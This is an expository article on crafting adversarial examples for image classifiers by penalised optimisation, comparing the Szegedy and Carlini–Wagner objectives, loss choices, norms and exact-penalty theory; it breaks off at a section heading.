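# Adversarial examples by penalised optimisation: trading loss against perturbation size, and the need for white-box access

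## Classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning model classifies wrongly, although it is close to one the model classifies correctly. With images, the difference can be too small for a person to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied, by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change to the image and a loss that falls as the model moves towards the wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner (2016) described the best-known attack of this kind in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Such attacks follow the gradient of a loss with respect to the input, and an attacker needs the model's parameters to compute that gradient exactly.

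### The classifier and its loss

A classifier is a function of two things: an input x and a set of parameters θ, the weights and biases that training has fixed. For a grey-scale image, x is a list of n pixel intensities between 0 and 1. A colour image has three such numbers per pixel. Carlini and Wagner tested their attacks on three labelled image collections that recur throughout this literature:

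- MNIST holds handwritten digits, 0 to 9, as grey-scale images of 28 by 28 pixels.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, which Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, divides into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- ImageNet holds more than 14 million hand-labelled photographs, of which attack papers generally use a selection with 1,000 classes.

All layers of the network except the last step turn x into a vector Z(x) of real numbers, the logits, with one score for each class. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

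F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

We interpret F(x)ᵢ as the probability that x belongs to class i, and the classifier's label C(x) is the class with the highest probability. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the class with the largest logit also has the highest probability.

Training also needs a measure of error, and for classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class y:

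L(θ, x, y) = −log F(x)ᵧ

The loss is close to 0 when the model gives the correct class a probability close to 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

Suppose a toy classifier assigns four-pixel images to class A or B using the logits Z_A = 2x₂ + x₃ and Z_B = 2x₁. For the image x = (0.60, 0.30, 0.70, 0.99), Z_A is 1.30 and Z_B is 1.20. Softmax gives A a probability of 0.525 and B 0.475, so the classifier labels the image A. If A is correct, the loss is 0.644.

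### Two gradients of one loss

The gradient of a function lists, for each variable, how fast the function rises as that variable increases slightly. Since the loss depends on both θ and x, it has a gradient with respect to each. Training holds the images fixed and moves the weights θ against ∇θL, which lowers the loss. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, describe an attack that instead holds θ fixed and changes the input x to raise the loss. Backpropagation can compute either gradient by carrying derivatives backwards through the network, layer by layer.

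For the toy classifier, ∇ₓL is the probability of B times the difference between B's weights and A's, or 0.475 × (2, −2, −1, 0) = (0.95, −0.95, −0.475, 0). Brightening the first pixel raises the loss, brightening the second or third lowers it, and brightening the fourth has no effect. The gradient with respect to A's weights is −0.475x. The formula for ∇ₓL contains the weights, so even in this simple case an attacker needs θ to compute it.

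### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

The perturbation δ is the difference between the changed input and the original. An untargeted attack succeeds when C(x + δ) ≠ y, while a targeted attack succeeds only when C(x + δ) = t, where t is a wrong class the attacker chose beforehand. Carlini and Wagner study targeted attacks. They regard an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the result closest to the original. Difficulty depends on t, so they report results for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest.

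In the toy case, δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) changes the label to B by lowering Z_A to 1.22 and raising Z_B to 1.26. Whether δ counts as small depends on how distance is measured. The usual measures come from the p-norm, ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). L∞ is its limit as p goes to infinity, and L0 counts the nonzero entries of δ.

| Distance | What it measures | Value for δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
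| L0 | number of pixels that change | 2 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.07 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.05 |
| L∞ | largest change to any one pixel | 0.04 |

An attack that minimises L0 changes few pixels, possibly by a lot, while one that minimises L∞ tends to change nearly all of them slightly. L1 also favours sparse changes. Chan (2020), in *Adversarial Attack*, describes it as a convex substitute for L0, and its convexity makes it easier to optimise. Carlini and Wagner caution that none of these distances perfectly measures how similar images look to people.

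Distortion figures from different papers may not be directly comparable. Szegedy and colleagues divide the sum of squared pixel changes by the number of pixels before taking the square root, so for a 784-pixel MNIST image their figure is the L2 distance divided by 28. An average distortion of 0.065 in their results corresponds to an L2 distance of about 1.8.

Adversarial perturbations with an average distortion of 0.065 reduced one small MNIST network's accuracy on its training images from 100% to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the same network, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused errors on only 4.3% of the images. The direction of the perturbation evidently matters far more than its length.

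In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation that requires only a linear score, a weighted sum of the inputs. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by ε times the number of inputs times the average size of a weight. With more inputs, the shift grows but the L∞ distance stays at ε. For 784 pixels, an average weight size of 0.1 and an ε of 0.01, the score moves by 0.78. Random changes mostly cancel out in such a sum. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

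The changed image must also satisfy the box constraint, x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ, which keeps every pixel in its valid range. The fourth pixel of the toy image is 0.99, so it can increase by at most 0.01 but decrease by up to 0.99.

### Smallest change or highest loss

An attacker wants a small perturbation and a badly fooled model, and the two wishes conflict. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, sort the methods by which of the two the attacker holds fixed. A minimum-norm attack insists on a wrong answer and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces one:

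minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The targeted version replaces the condition on the label with C(x + δ) = t. Szegedy and colleagues posed this problem with the L2 distance and noted that solving it exactly is hard in general.

Finding the smallest perturbation that changes the label is easy for a linear classifier. Chan points out that the inputs a linear classifier assigns to a given class form a convex region with flat sides, so the nearest point under L2 is the solution of a quadratic programme, a standard, tractable problem. The toy classifier is simple enough to solve by hand. A leads B by 0.10, and that lead equals −2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃. Under L∞, the smallest change that erases the lead moves each of the first three pixels by 0.02, since 0.02 × (2 + 2 + 1) = 0.10. Under L2, the smallest change is proportional to the weights and has a length of 0.033. Under L0 or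 L1, changing a single pixel is enough, for instance raising the first by 0.05. Slightly larger changes turn the label to B. The perturbation in the table, with an L2 distance of 0.05, is therefore about 1.5 times as long as necessary.

A fixed-budget attack turns the problem round. The attacker sets a limit ε on the size of the perturbation and looks for the highest loss within it:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

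The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues attempts this in one step under the L∞ distance:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.25, a shallow softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the perturbed MNIST test images. The method is fast, but it does not minimise the perturbation. On the toy image with ε = 0.04, it moves pixels by the full 0.04, twice as far as needed to change the label.

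Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)))

where Π, the projection, returns any point that has left the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For L∞ this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. Mądry and colleagues ran the method from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and the final losses for each image clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other attacks relying on gradients alone would rarely do much better, while granting that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

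Researchers usually judge a fixed-budget attack by its success rate, the share of images it turns into adversarial examples within ε, and a minimum-norm attack by the mean or median size of its perturbations. Cinà and colleagues object that these measures do not allow a direct comparison between the two families. However, a run of a minimum-norm attack gives more information, because once it has found a perturbation for every image, the success rate at any ε is the share of perturbations no larger than ε.

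### What the attacker knows

Every formula above that contains ∇ₓL assumes that the attacker can compute this gradient. The standard terms for such assumptions come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system. The general definition in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues includes the training data, and it classes an attacker who knows the parameters but not the training data as grey-box. Their definition for attacks that modify the inputs of a trained model is slightly inconsistent with this, because it requires only the architecture and the parameters. Carlini and Wagner make the same assumption, and computing a gradient does not require the training data. Few attackers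 outside a laboratory have white-box access to a system they want to fool. Researchers study it mainly to test models and defences against the worst case.

Black-box access means the attacker can send inputs and see outputs, and knows little or nothing else. The outputs may be scores for each class or only the final label. The attacker learns much less from a label alone, since it stays the same until the input crosses into another class. Grey-box access covers everything between black-box and white-box access, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights.

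## Turning a constraint into a weighted sum

A targeted minimum-norm attack looks for the shortest δ with C(x + δ) = t. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that this problem has no closed-form solution when the classifier is a neural network. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) say in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that mixed-integer programming, in which some variables take only whole-number values, can solve it exactly for certain small networks. For larger networks, attackers use iterative gradient-based methods, which have difficulty handling the condition C(x + δ) = t.

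### Why a class label gives no gradient

A classifier's label stays the same until another logit overtakes the highest one. In the toy classifier, raising the first pixel from 0.60 to 0.64 cuts A's lead from 0.10 to 0.02, but the label changes to B only when the pixel passes 0.65. The label's derivative is therefore zero on both sides of 0.65 and undefined at 0.65, so gradient descent on the label would never move away from the original image.

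The logits change gradually, however. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, follow Carlini and Wagner in replacing the condition on the label with an inequality between logits. For a targeted attack, it is

m(δ) = max{Z(x + δ)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x + δ)ₜ ≤ 0

The margin m is the strongest other class's lead over the target. It is positive at the original image, zero on the boundary of the target class and negative inside it. A tie counts as success here, as in Carlini and Wagner's formulation.

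The attacker can now compute a gradient for the constraint but still needs a way to enforce it. Gradient descent on the distance alone would stay at δ = 0, where the distance is smallest. Projection is easy for a box or an L∞ ball, but there is no comparable formula for the region that a deep network assigns to class t. Liang and colleagues describe the constraint as highly nonlinear and list penalty methods as one way to handle it. A penalty method replaces the constraint with a weighted term in the objective that grows as the constraint is violated.

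### The objectives of Szegedy and of Carlini and Wagner

Szegedy and colleagues attacked their networks by solving

minimise c · ‖δ‖ + L(θ, x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here L is typically the cross-entropy, computed with the target class in place of the correct one. Carlini and Wagner describe this attack with the distance written as a squared L2 norm.

For a fixed c, Szegedy and colleagues minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a method that estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients and uses it to choose each step. Their version accepts limits on each variable, so they could enforce the box constraint directly. After each run, they checked whether the model assigned the result to class t, then changed c and ran the optimiser again. On AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, a tenth of the average for the small MNIST network.

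Carlini and Wagner put the weight on the other term:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

They require f to be zero or negative exactly when the model gives the target class. Several functions meet this condition, and the choice among them strongly affects the results. One of the simplest is the hinge, f = max(m, 0), which is the margin m cut off at zero. Although the general formula uses an unsquared norm, their L2 attack minimises the squared distance.

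Dividing Szegedy's sum by c gives ‖δ‖ + (1/c) · L, which has the same minimisers. A large c in Szegedy's formula therefore corresponds to a small c in Carlini and Wagner's. From here on, c is the weight on the loss unless stated otherwise.

Szegedy and colleagues describe their search as finding the minimum c > 0 for which the minimiser has the target label, but this does not fit their formula. Their c multiplies the distance, so lowering it reduces the penalty on long perturbations, and the attack succeeds more easily but with larger changes. If it succeeds at one small c, it generally succeeds at every smaller one too, so there is no minimum. The search should instead find the largest c that still succeeds. The minimum would suit Carlini and Wagner's formula, and they do recommend the smallest c that works. Their summary of Szegedy and colleagues' attack avoids the problem by describing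 a search for the c that yields the closest adversarial example. The small distortions that Szegedy and colleagues report suggest that the error is in their text, not their experiments.

### A linear example

A case with two pixels and a linear margin shows what each choice of loss and distance does. Let

m(δ) = 2 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂ = 2 − a·δ, with a = (3, 4)

and leave the box constraint aside. The vector a has length 5, so a step of length r in its direction lowers the margin by 5r, more than a step of that length in any other direction. The shortest perturbation that brings the margin to zero therefore has length 2/5 = 0.4, and is δ = (0.24, 0.32).

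Consider first the squared L2 distance with a hinge loss:

‖δ‖² + c · max(2 − a·δ, 0)

While the margin is positive, the gradient of this sum is 2δ − c·a, which is zero at δ = (c/2)·a, a perturbation of length 2.5c. With c = 0.08, the minimiser is (0.12, 0.16), which has length 0.2 and leaves a margin of 1. The attack fails because this perturbation goes only halfway. With c = 0.16, the minimiser is exactly (0.24, 0.32).

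The minimum stays on the boundary for every c from 0.16 upwards. Just short of the boundary, each unit of extra length adds 0.8 to the squared distance and takes 5c off the weighted hinge, so extra length lowers the total when 5c is more than 0.8, or c is more than 0.16. Past the boundary the hinge is flat at zero, and extra length only adds to the distance.

With the unsquared norm, each unit of length adds 1 to the objective, starting from δ = 0. If 5c is less than 1, no step lowers the objective, and the minimiser is the original image. Once c exceeds 0.2, every step up to the boundary lowers the objective, and the minimiser jumps to the exact answer. At c = 0.2, all the points on the straight line from the original image to the boundary give the same objective value. The squared norm has a slope of zero at δ = 0, so any positive c produces a nonzero perturbation.

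The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(m)), is what the cross-entropy for the target becomes when there are only two classes. It is smooth, and it keeps falling after the class has changed. Combined with the squared distance, it gives a minimiser δ = s·a with

2s = c / (1 + exp(25s − 2))

On the boundary, s is 0.08 and the right-hand side is c/2, so c must be 0.32. With c = 0.16, the minimiser has a length of about 0.27, which is too short to reach the boundary. With c = 3.2, its length is about 0.83, more than twice what is necessary.

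The table gives the length of the minimiser for these cases and for two other losses, the margin with no cut-off and the square of the hinge. The exact answer is 0.400.

| Distance and loss | c = 0.08 | c = 0.16 | c = 0.32 | c = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared norm, margin with no cut-off | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 8.000 |
| Squared norm, hinge | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Unsquared norm, hinge | 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
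| Squared norm, squared hinge | 0.267 | 0.320 | 0.356 | 0.395 |
| Squared norm, logistic loss | 0.155 | 0.265 | 0.400 | 0.831 |

In Szegedy's convention, where c multiplies the distance, the logistic attack succeeds for every c up to 1/0.32 = 3.125, and the largest of these values gives the shortest perturbation. At c = 1/3.2, or about 0.31, the perturbation has length 0.83, and its length grows without limit as c approaches zero.

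### Lagrangians, penalties and exact penalties

The squared distance plus c times the margin, with no cut-off, is the problem's Lagrangian. The constrained optimum is a stationary point of this sum only if c equals the Lagrange multiplier λ. Here, stationarity requires 2δ = λ·a at δ = (0.24, 0.32), which gives λ = 0.16. The same calculation with the unsquared norm gives λ = 0.2, so squaring the distance changes the multiplier, although it does not affect which adversarial example is closest.

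The multiplier is also the rate at which the smallest squared distance grows as the attacker requires a larger lead for the target class. For a lead of k, the shortest perturbation has length (2 + k)/5, and its square grows at a rate of 0.16 per unit of lead when k is zero. For a linear margin that starts at m₀, the multiplier for the squared distance is 2m₀/‖a‖². An image with the same starting margin and a gradient ten times as long has a multiplier a hundred times smaller. Rony and colleagues note that the best weight in real attacks varies by orders of magnitude between images and models, which is why these attacks have to search for it.

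A Lagrangian with a fixed weight is sensitive to errors in that weight, because the margin keeps falling after the class has changed. Doubling the weight from 0.16 to 0.32 doubles the length of the perturbation.

*Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a chapter of Nocedal and Wright's textbook *Numerical Optimization* (2006), defines a penalty more narrowly, as a term that is positive where a point violates the constraint and zero everywhere else. The hinge and squared hinge meet this definition, but the logistic loss and cross-entropy do not, because they remain positive after the attack has succeeded. Szegedy and colleagues call their approach a penalty function method, but its loss is not a penalty by this definition.

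Nocedal and Wright call a penalty exact if a single minimisation, with a suitable finite weight, can return the solution of the constrained problem. The squared hinge is not exact. In the linear example it leaves a margin of 2/(1 + 25c), which shrinks as c grows but never reaches zero. A quadratic penalty has the same defect in their textbook example of minimising x₁ + x₂ on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 2, where the solution is (−1, −1). A weight of 1 gives a point near (−1.1, −1.1), and a weight of 10 gives a much closer point, but neither gives the solution.

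An approximate solution like this may be good enough in engineering, where violating a constraint slightly often does no harm. It is more of a problem for an attack, because a perturbation that stops just short of the decision boundary doesn't change the label. The attacker can compensate by requiring the target class to score higher than every other class by a small margin.

The minimum lies a little short of the boundary because the penalty is smooth. Such a penalty is zero on the boundary and never negative, so its slope there must be zero. The distance still has a slope of 0.8 at that point, and no finite weight on a slope of zero can balance it. Nocedal and Wright use this argument to show that penalties of this type must have a kink to be exact.

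The hinge has such a kink. Nocedal and Wright illustrate it with the problem of minimising x subject to x ≥ 1. Adding μ · max(1 − x, 0) to the objective puts the minimum exactly at x = 1 for every μ above 1, which is the problem's multiplier. For μ below 1, the sum falls as x decreases. They also state the general theorem for strict local solutions, which are allowed points with a lower objective than any other allowed point nearby. If such a solution satisfies the usual first-order conditions, it is a local minimiser of the penalised objective for every weight above its largest multiplier. The thresholds of 0.16 and 0.2 in the linear example are instances of this rule.

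An exact penalty still depends on the multiplier, but the attacker only needs a weight above it. However, the gradient jumps at the solution. In the linear example it changes from 2δ − c·a on one side of the boundary to 2δ on the other, so an optimiser with fixed steps tends to cross back and forth. A larger c makes the jump larger, which is one reason attackers do not choose a very large weight.

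### Are the two problems equivalent?

Carlini and Wagner state, but do not prove, that their weighted sum is equivalent to the constrained problem, meaning that for some c > 0 the two have the same optimal solution. Whether this is true depends on the shape of the problem and the choice of f.

Replacing a constraint with a weighted sum works best when the problem is convex. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), who argue against fixed penalty weights in deep learning, give the standard result in *Position*. If the objective and the constraint functions are convex and differentiable, and Lagrange multipliers exist at an interior solution, that solution also minimises the weighted sum whose weights equal the multipliers. It is the only minimiser if the objective is strictly convex. The squared norm is strictly convex but the unsquared norm is not, which is why so many points tie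 at c = 0.2.

A targeted attack on a linear classifier has this convex structure. The difference between any other class's logit and the target's is linear in δ, and the largest of several linear functions is convex. In an untargeted attack, the constraint instead involves the smallest of several linear functions, which is generally not convex with three or more classes.

Szegedy and colleagues say that their method would find the closest adversarial example exactly if the loss were convex. The linear example confirms this for two classes, provided that c has the right value. With more classes, a convex loss does not guarantee it. The shortest perturbation usually ends at the boundary between the target and a single rival class, and for a linear classifier its direction depends only on the weights of those two classes. The gradient of the cross-entropy also contains the weights of all the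 other classes, in proportion to their probabilities. Minimising the sum can therefore lead to a different point on the boundary, and changing c does not generally correct the direction. A hinge loss on the margin avoids this problem because it depends only on the target and the strongest rival.

#### What a weighted sum can miss

Deep networks are not convex functions of their inputs, so there may be no c for which minimising the weighted sum solves the constrained problem. A trade-off curve shows the shortest distance that achieves each value of the margin. Minimising the weighted sum is like sliding a straight line, with a slope set by c, towards this curve until it touches. The line can touch the curve only where the curve coincides with its convex envelope, the lower edge of a string pulled tight around it. Where the curve bulges above this envelope, minimising the weighted sum cannot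 find the points on the bulge for any c.

Ramirez and colleagues give a one-dimensional example:

minimise cos(x) subject to sin(x) ≤ ε, with x between 0 and π/2

For an attack, the cosine would stand for the distance and the sine for the quantity that must become small enough. With x between 0 and π/2 and the constraint sin(x) ≤ 0.6, the solution is x = arcsin(0.6), or about 0.64, where the cosine is 0.8. No value of c puts the minimum of the weighted sum cos(x) + c · sin(x) at that point. For c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which violates the constraint, and for c above 1 it is at 0, which satisfies the constraint by far more than necessary. At c = 1, both ends are minima. Setting c to the solution's Lagrange multiplier, 0.75, makes 0.64 a stationary point, but the sum is concave, so that point is a maximum. On a plot of the cosine against the sine, the trade-off curve is a quarter of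 a circle, and a straight line moving outwards from the origin can first touch it only at its ends.

This failure does not extend to every weighted sum. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise only violations of a constraint. Replacing the sine by a hinge in their example gives

cos(x) + c · max(sin(x) − 0.6, 0)

This sum is 0.8 at the correct solution and 0.4c at π/2. For c above 2, the correct solution is the overall minimum. The cut-off sets the violation to zero at every allowed point, so the solution now lies at an end of the trade-off curve, where a steep enough line can touch it.

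The example also shows the difference between local and global exactness. When the weight is above the multiplier of 0.75, the solution is a local minimum of the hinge version, as the theorem for exact penalties requires. But for weights between 0.75 and 2, the sum is lower at π/2. A non-convex problem can therefore need a weight well above the multiplier before its solution becomes the sum's global minimum.

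The same difficulty can arise in an attack when the margin falls slowly near the original image and faster further away. The first steps then lengthen the perturbation without reducing the margin much, so a weighted sum may be lowest near the image even though a successful perturbation exists.

#### What survives for neural networks

For Carlini and Wagner's objective with f = max(m, 0), one half of the equivalence holds without assuming convexity. Suppose the global minimiser of the sum fools the model. Any shorter perturbation that also fooled it would have f = 0 and therefore a smaller sum, which is a contradiction. The minimiser therefore gives the closest adversarial example.

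The other half, that some finite c makes the global minimiser fool the model, needs the margin to fall at a nonzero rate as the perturbation reaches the boundary. For example, if the perturbation is a single variable δ and the margin is (1 − δ)², the margin touches zero at δ = 1 without crossing it. The sum δ² + c(1 − δ)² is then smallest at δ = c/(1 + c), which is below 1 for every finite c, so the attack never succeeds. This is a special case, and a margin that crosses zero with a nonzero slope does not have this problem. The textbook theorem also assumes differentiable constraints, but Carlini and Wagner's networks use ReLU units, whose output has a kink at zero. The theorem applies directly to solutions that do not lie on such a kink.

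Their statement therefore holds for the hinge under mild conditions, if c is large enough and the optimiser finds the global minimum, but it does not hold for every f that meets their definition. For example, a shifted cross-entropy, one of the functions they test, keeps changing after the attack succeeds, so it can miss the solution as a Lagrangian can.

A global minimum is the harder requirement to meet in practice. A gradient method stops at a local minimum, and an exact penalty keeps every strict local solution of the original problem as a local minimum once c exceeds that solution's multipliers. Some of these solutions may be adversarial examples much further from the input than the closest one, and increasing c does not remove them.

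The search can also end without an adversarial example. Nocedal and Wright describe infeasible stationary points, which violate the constraint even though no small step reduces the violation to first order. In an attack, this would be a point where the margin is still positive but its gradient is zero. Increasing c only draws the search closer to such a point. Liang and colleagues caution more generally that penalty methods do not guarantee a result that satisfies the original constraint.

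An attacker can detect this kind of failure by running the model once on the result and reading the label, but no test that quick shows whether a successful perturbation is the shortest possible. Scionis and colleagues therefore treat the distance returned by any gradient-based attack as an upper bound on the true minimum. They note that different solvers, or different settings of one solver, can return different distances for the same image.

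Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that their results are approximations because neural networks are not convex. On MNIST, they measured an average distortion of 0.062 for a linear softmax classifier and 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers. The linear classifier's loss is convex in the input, so for any given c, L-BFGS cannot get stuck in an inferior local minimum. The network may have many such minima, so the true average distance to the closest adversarial example could be well below 0.058.

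## Choosing the loss that measures success

Carlini and Wagner require f to be at most zero exactly when the model gives the target class t. The cut-off margin max(m, 0) is only one of the functions that meet this rule. The optimiser also needs a gradient of useful size all the way from the original image to the decision boundary, and some of these functions do not provide one.

### Seven candidates

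Carlini and Wagner compared seven functions, which use the cross-entropy, the probabilities or the logits. In the table, Fᵢ is the probability of class i at x + δ, m is the margin in logits as before, and q is the same margin in probabilities, max{Fᵢ : i ≠ t} − Fₜ.

| Function | Formula | Based on | At most zero when |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | −log Fₜ − 1 | cross-entropy | Fₜ is at least 0.37 |
| f₂ | max(q, 0) | probabilities | no class beats t |
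| f₃ | log(1 + exp(q)) − log 2 | probabilities | no class beats t |
| f₄ | max(0.5 − Fₜ, 0) | probabilities | Fₜ is at least 0.5 |
| f₅ | −log(2Fₜ) | cross-entropy | Fₜ is at least 0.5 |
| f₆ | max(m, 0) | logits | no class beats t |
| f₇ | log(1 + exp(m)) − log 2 | logits | no class beats t |

The formulas for f₁ and f₅ given here differ from the printed ones, which contain errors. Carlini and Wagner print f₁ as 1 minus the cross-entropy, but minimising that would make the target class less likely. They print f₅ as −log(2Fₜ − 2), but 2Fₜ − 2 is never positive, so the logarithm is undefined. The simplest repair is −log(2Fₜ), which is the cross-entropy minus log 2. This differs from the corrected f₁ only by a constant, so it has the same gradient, yet Carlini and Wagner measured clearly different distances for the two. They probably used a different function for f₅ in their experiments.

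Even after these corrections, f₁, f₄ and f₅ break the rule when there are more than two classes. f₁ is negative when the target has a probability of 0.4, even though another class may have 0.6. Conversely, a probability of 0.11 can be the highest among ten classes, but f₄ and f₅ stay positive until the target reaches 0.5. The constants in f₁ and f₅ don't affect the gradient, so for these two the mistake only matters if the attacker judges success by the sign of f instead of checking the predicted label.

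Carlini later turned the list into an exercise for language models, *find bug in paper*, in which they have to find the incorrect equations. Its answer key lists f₁, f₃, f₄, f₅ and f₇ as wrong. This looks mistaken for f₃ and f₇, because log(1 + exp(q)) increases with q and equals log 2 at q = 0, and the same is true with m in place of q. Both functions are therefore at most zero exactly when no other class scores higher than the target.

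### The comparison on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 MNIST instances with each function and searched for a suitable c every time. The table gives the mean L2 distance, with the success rate in brackets, for the version of the attack that keeps pixels in range with a change of variables.

| Function | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
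| f₂ | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| f₃ | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| f₄ | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| f₅ | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
| f₆ | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| f₇ | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

The logit margin f₆ always succeeded, and no other function that always succeeded found shorter perturbations. The three functions based on probabilities failed on most of the hardest targets. Their short mean distances there cover only the successful attacks, which were presumably on the easiest images. Clipping pixels back into range after each step, instead of changing variables, raised these three functions' success rates on the hardest targets to 53%, 59% and 35%. Carlini and Wagner found the same ranking on CIFAR-10.

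In these figures, cross-entropy (f₁) ranks last only among the functions that always succeeded, although they call it the worst performer of all. Its distances were 25% to 29% greater than those with f₆, but an attacker who needs a particular wrong answer would surely prefer it to a loss that fails on four images in five.

### Why probabilities give poor gradients

To explain the differences, Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from each original image to its adversarial example, for the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The target's logit changed almost linearly along this line, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability therefore follows a logistic curve, which is nearly flat at first and steep close to the boundary.

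A two-class model shows how much this matters. The table gives the rate at which three of the losses fall per unit decrease in the margin. At m = 0, the figures for f₄ and f₆ are the rates just before the boundary.

| Margin m | Fₜ | f₄ (probability) | f₁ (cross-entropy) | f₆ (logit margin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.0000008 | 0.0000008 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 1 |
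| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| −7 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0 |

With an unsquared norm, the perturbation leaves the original image only if c times the length of the loss's gradient is greater than 1. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ around the original image, so c has to be about a million for the perturbation to start growing. At the closest adversarial example, the gradient had grown to about 2⁻¹ and a c of 2 would have been enough, so no single c suits the whole path. With c at a million, the loss term outweighs the distance term as soon as the perturbation leaves the flat region, and the optimiser follows the direction that lowers the loss fastest, regardless of how large the perturbation becomes. When Carlini and Wagner tried constants from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the average constant for f₄ was indeed 10⁶.

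Squaring the norm does not make the attack work, because with c = 1 and a gradient of 2⁻²⁰, the perturbation would be only about 0.0000005 long.

#### Does the argument apply to cross-entropy?

Carlini and Wagner apply the same argument to f₁ and even attribute the two gradient measurements to it, on the grounds that its gradient is that of Fₜ. This is true of f₄, apart from the sign, but not of cross-entropy. The gradient of −log Fₜ is −∇Fₜ / Fₜ, and dividing by a tiny probability cancels the tiny gradient. Written in logits, it is

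∇(−log Fₜ) = Σ Fᵢ · (∇Zᵢ − ∇Zₜ), summed over all i ≠ t

The weights Fᵢ add up to 1 − Fₜ, which is close to 1 at the original image. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, analyse three stages of an attack. While the model is confident in some other class, the gradient of the cross-entropy is approximately the difference between that class's logit gradient and the target's, which is also the gradient of the logit margin. The cross-entropy gradient weakens when the model becomes unsure, and approaches zero only after the model has become confident in the target.

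They also compared the losses on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 network, adding the same amount of perturbation at every step. Cross-entropy took an average of 55 steps to produce the target label, compared with 95 for the logit margin. It also required the least total L2 perturbation. The experiment had no distance term and no search for c, so it compares only the perturbation directions that the losses produce, not complete minimum-norm attacks. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that cross-entropy gives a poor gradient on the way to the boundary.

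Something else must explain the longer perturbations on MNIST. The cross-entropy equals log(1 + Σ exp(Zᵢ − Zₜ)), with the sum over all classes except the target, and f₇ keeps only the largest term of that sum. Both losses are smooth and keep falling after the attack succeeds, but the distances for f₇ are at most 3% greater than those for f₆, so neither property can explain a gap of more than 25%. The remaining difference is that cross-entropy penalises the scores of all the other classes, although the attacker only needs the target's score to exceed the highest of them. This is a plausible cause, but numerical error in computing very small probabilities could also have contributed.

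### Cross-entropy in untargeted attacks

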